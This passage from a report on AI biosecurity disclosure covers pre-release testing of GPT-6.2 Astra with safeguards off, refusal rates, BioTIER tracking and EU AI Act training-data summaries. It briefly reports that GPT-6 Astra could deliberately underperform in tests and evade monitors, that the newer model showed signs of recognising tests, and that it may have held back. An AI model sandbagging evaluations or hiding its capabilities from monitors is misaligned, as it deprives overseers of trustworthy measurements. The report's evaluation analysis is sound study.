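Later cards are vaguer. For GPT-5, OpenAI mentioned safety classifiers that help keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about filtering, and the only purpose it names is to reduce personal information. An outsider can't tell from that sentence whether OpenAI removed any biology material. The overview also attributes part of the model's better alignment to the composition of the pretraining data, the kind of effect Tice and colleagues measured, but doesn't explain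 what OpenAI changed.

### One model under several sets of safeguards

If a developer doesn't disclose what it removed, testers can still look for the knowledge in the finished model. They need access to versions without safeguards, because they can't tell what a model knows if it refuses to answer. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses the biological risks of AI, received such access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release.

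SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes versions of the same underlying model that differed in their safeguards. The released product combines a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with classifiers, run outside the model, that block a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have done. SecureBio also tested versions with the biology classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" version with neither kind of biological safeguard.

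With the classifiers off, the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored about the same on a revised test that allows fewer shortcuts, so its score probably doesn't depend on the kind of clues that inflated scores on WMDP-Bio.

Another test measured whether the model would help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The railfree version scored 69.8%, so the model was capable of much of the task. These are the shares of requests that each version refused:

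| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Outside biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions with full production safeguards | On | 100% |
| First version with classifiers off | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with classifiers off | Off | 100% |
| Railfree | Off | 0% |

SecureBio reported the 2.1% refusal rate to OpenAI on 30 October and on 6 November received updated versions in which the model itself always refused. The 2.1% slightly overstates how willing the first version was to help, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and carried on. SecureBio points out that a user could still apply the resulting advice to a harmful sequence.

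In this case, the protection came from refusals and classifiers. The model had enough knowledge and skill to do well on both tests, but an outsider who tried only the public product would have seen every request on the second blocked. A user may still find a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, or the company may switch the classifiers off for trusted customers. Either can give someone access to knowledge already in the weights. If the weights lacked that knowledge, the same person would also have to supply it in context or retrain the model.

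The results don't show whether OpenAI filtered biology out of GPT-6.2 Astra's training data. If it did, the model might have scored higher than 61% without the filter. Either way, the model did far better than the experts on the virology test.

#### Leaving refusals out of a score

The 61% is a *refusal-corrected* score, which counts only the questions that the model answered:

score = right answers / (questions asked − questions refused)

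Leaving refusals out of the score avoids treating them as ignorance, but it can introduce a different error. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. It refuses 50, including 20 it would have got right, and answers 40 of the other 50 correctly. Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of 40%, which is below the true 60% because the model could have answered 20 of the refused questions. Leaving refusals out gives 80%, which is too high because the refused questions were harder for the model than the rest.

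In an earlier assessment, SecureBio compared a pre-release model with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 on two biology tests. The two older models refused 35–90% of the questions but scored higher than the pre-release model on those they answered. They may have known more, or they may have refused the questions they would have got wrong. The virology result for GPT-6.2 Astra looks more reliable, because four versions with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62%.

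#### Knowledge without new ideas

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed weaknesses. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a test of molecular biology and on another of highly specialised biological knowledge. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to see whether a railfree version would suggest dangerous ideas in response to short, open-ended prompts. The experts found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats, according to the system card passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

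That suggests the model lacked a skill more than facts, since it evidently knew the concepts. It could do other complex work. When SecureBio asked the railfree version to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers about them, it exceeded some of the published results.

A low score could also mean that the model held back. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that the newer model may have held back in its biology tests, though more as a general concern than because of the scores. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. The two experts used a version without safeguards, so trained refusals probably don't explain their result, but the model could still have underperformed deliberately.

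### Refusals after release

A developer can change its classifiers at any time without retraining the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how much this can affect what users see. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts that experts sorted by risk. A model should refuse the most dangerous prompts for everyone, answer a second group only for verified researchers, and answer the rest, which are harmless or borderline, for anyone. One score is the share of risky prompts that the model refuses for a general user, and another is the share of permissible prompts that it answers.

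SecureBio found these changes when it repeated the test:

| Model | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Risky prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Risky prompts refused | 88.5% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Permissible prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 began answering about 50% more ordinary biology prompts, while its refusals of risky prompts stayed near 99%. If every refusal counted as ignorance, the model would seem to have learned that much more ordinary biology in a week. SecureBio traces the change to blocks outside the model. Anthropic said at about the same time that it had been reducing the number of harmless requests its classifiers stopped.

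At first Gemini itself declined or held back, but later almost all the refusals came from a classifier. This distinction helps testers because a classifier's block gives them no information about whether the model could have answered. An evasive reply from the model itself is harder to interpret, since it could come from ignorance or from training to withhold the answer.

Most of the other models that SecureBio tracks have been steady so far. But a model card describes safeguards only as they were at or just before release, so its refusal rates may no longer apply. A published knowledge score should stay valid longer if testers obtained it with the safeguards off and the developer hasn't changed the weights since.

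### The European summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Providers must use a form written by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

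Compliance started slowly. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, although many large developers had released updated models by then. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published summaries for newer models.

The six-page form asks about the provider, the size of the training data, each kind of source, copyright, and the removal of illegal content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should make training data more transparent and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The summary might be useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a company copied books from the web, but an overseer who wants to know about virology needs other information.

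OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) include these answers:

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a copy of much of the web | Common Crawl, and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
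| Main websites collected | Kinds of site, such as research, patent and legal sites | Kinds of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites |
| Models that wrote training text | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models | Kinds of model, including unreleased Anthropic models |
| Purposes of filtering | Quality, safety, privacy, copyright and illegal content | Illegal content |
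| Optional further information on processing | None | None |

Neither company names a subject that it removed or says how much it removed. OpenAI writes that it filtered for "quality and safety", which could cover anything from spam to virology. The form's question about removal concerns illegal content, so it doesn't cover legal material such as a scientific paper on how a virus enters a cell. Developers could report a filter for such material in the optional box at the end, but both companies wrote there that they had nothing to add.

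A useful entry could be short. For the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, it could give the rule for removing documents, the share of web documents removed (8.4%) and the drop in the biology score. Those details cover all three things that O'Brien and colleagues found missing, and none would help anyone build a weapon.

The size bands are too wide to reveal a filter indirectly. If a developer starts with 15 trillion tokens and removes 8.4%, it has

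15 × (1 − 0.084) ≈ 13.7 trillion

left, and ticks the same box as before. Suppose that the developers of the two invented lighthouse models had each used that much text. Their summaries could be identical, although model A had read about Edda Marrow and model B had never seen a word about lighthouses. OpenAI's summaries for two real models are nearly as hard to tell apart. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the description of the video data is the same as for GPT-6 Astra except for the model's name.

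Two of the answers do help show what a model knows or how it might behave. One is the last date the developer collected data, which was 6 August 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, so neither model can have learned about later events from that data. The other is about which models wrote synthetic training text, which an overseer needs to know because of subliminal learning. OpenAI names three of these models, but Anthropic mostly gives only their type, which isn't enough to find and test them.

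Developers may also be disclosing less than the form requires. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, they must list the websites they took the most data from, but both companies describe kinds of website instead. Blankvoort and colleagues have written 242 checks for whether a summary is complete, clear and useful. Stricter enforcement could therefore produce a much better account of where the text came from, though even a complete list of websites would only narrow down what a model might have been trained on.

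### What governments may see

Blankvoort and colleagues expect companies to meet most of the AI Act's requirements, other than the public summary, through internal and confidential documents. European officials may therefore learn more about a model than the public does.

The Act also has a companion Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they have signed. The code mentions filtering training data as one possible safety measure. But it is voluntary, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, and a company can rely on refusals and classifiers instead of filtering.

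OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before release, and that it began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI describes this as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government and doesn't cite a legal duty. Such a preview can reveal more about what a model knows than the European form, because officials see results from the trained model itself. How much they learn depends on which subjects the testers chose and whether the safeguards were off during testing.
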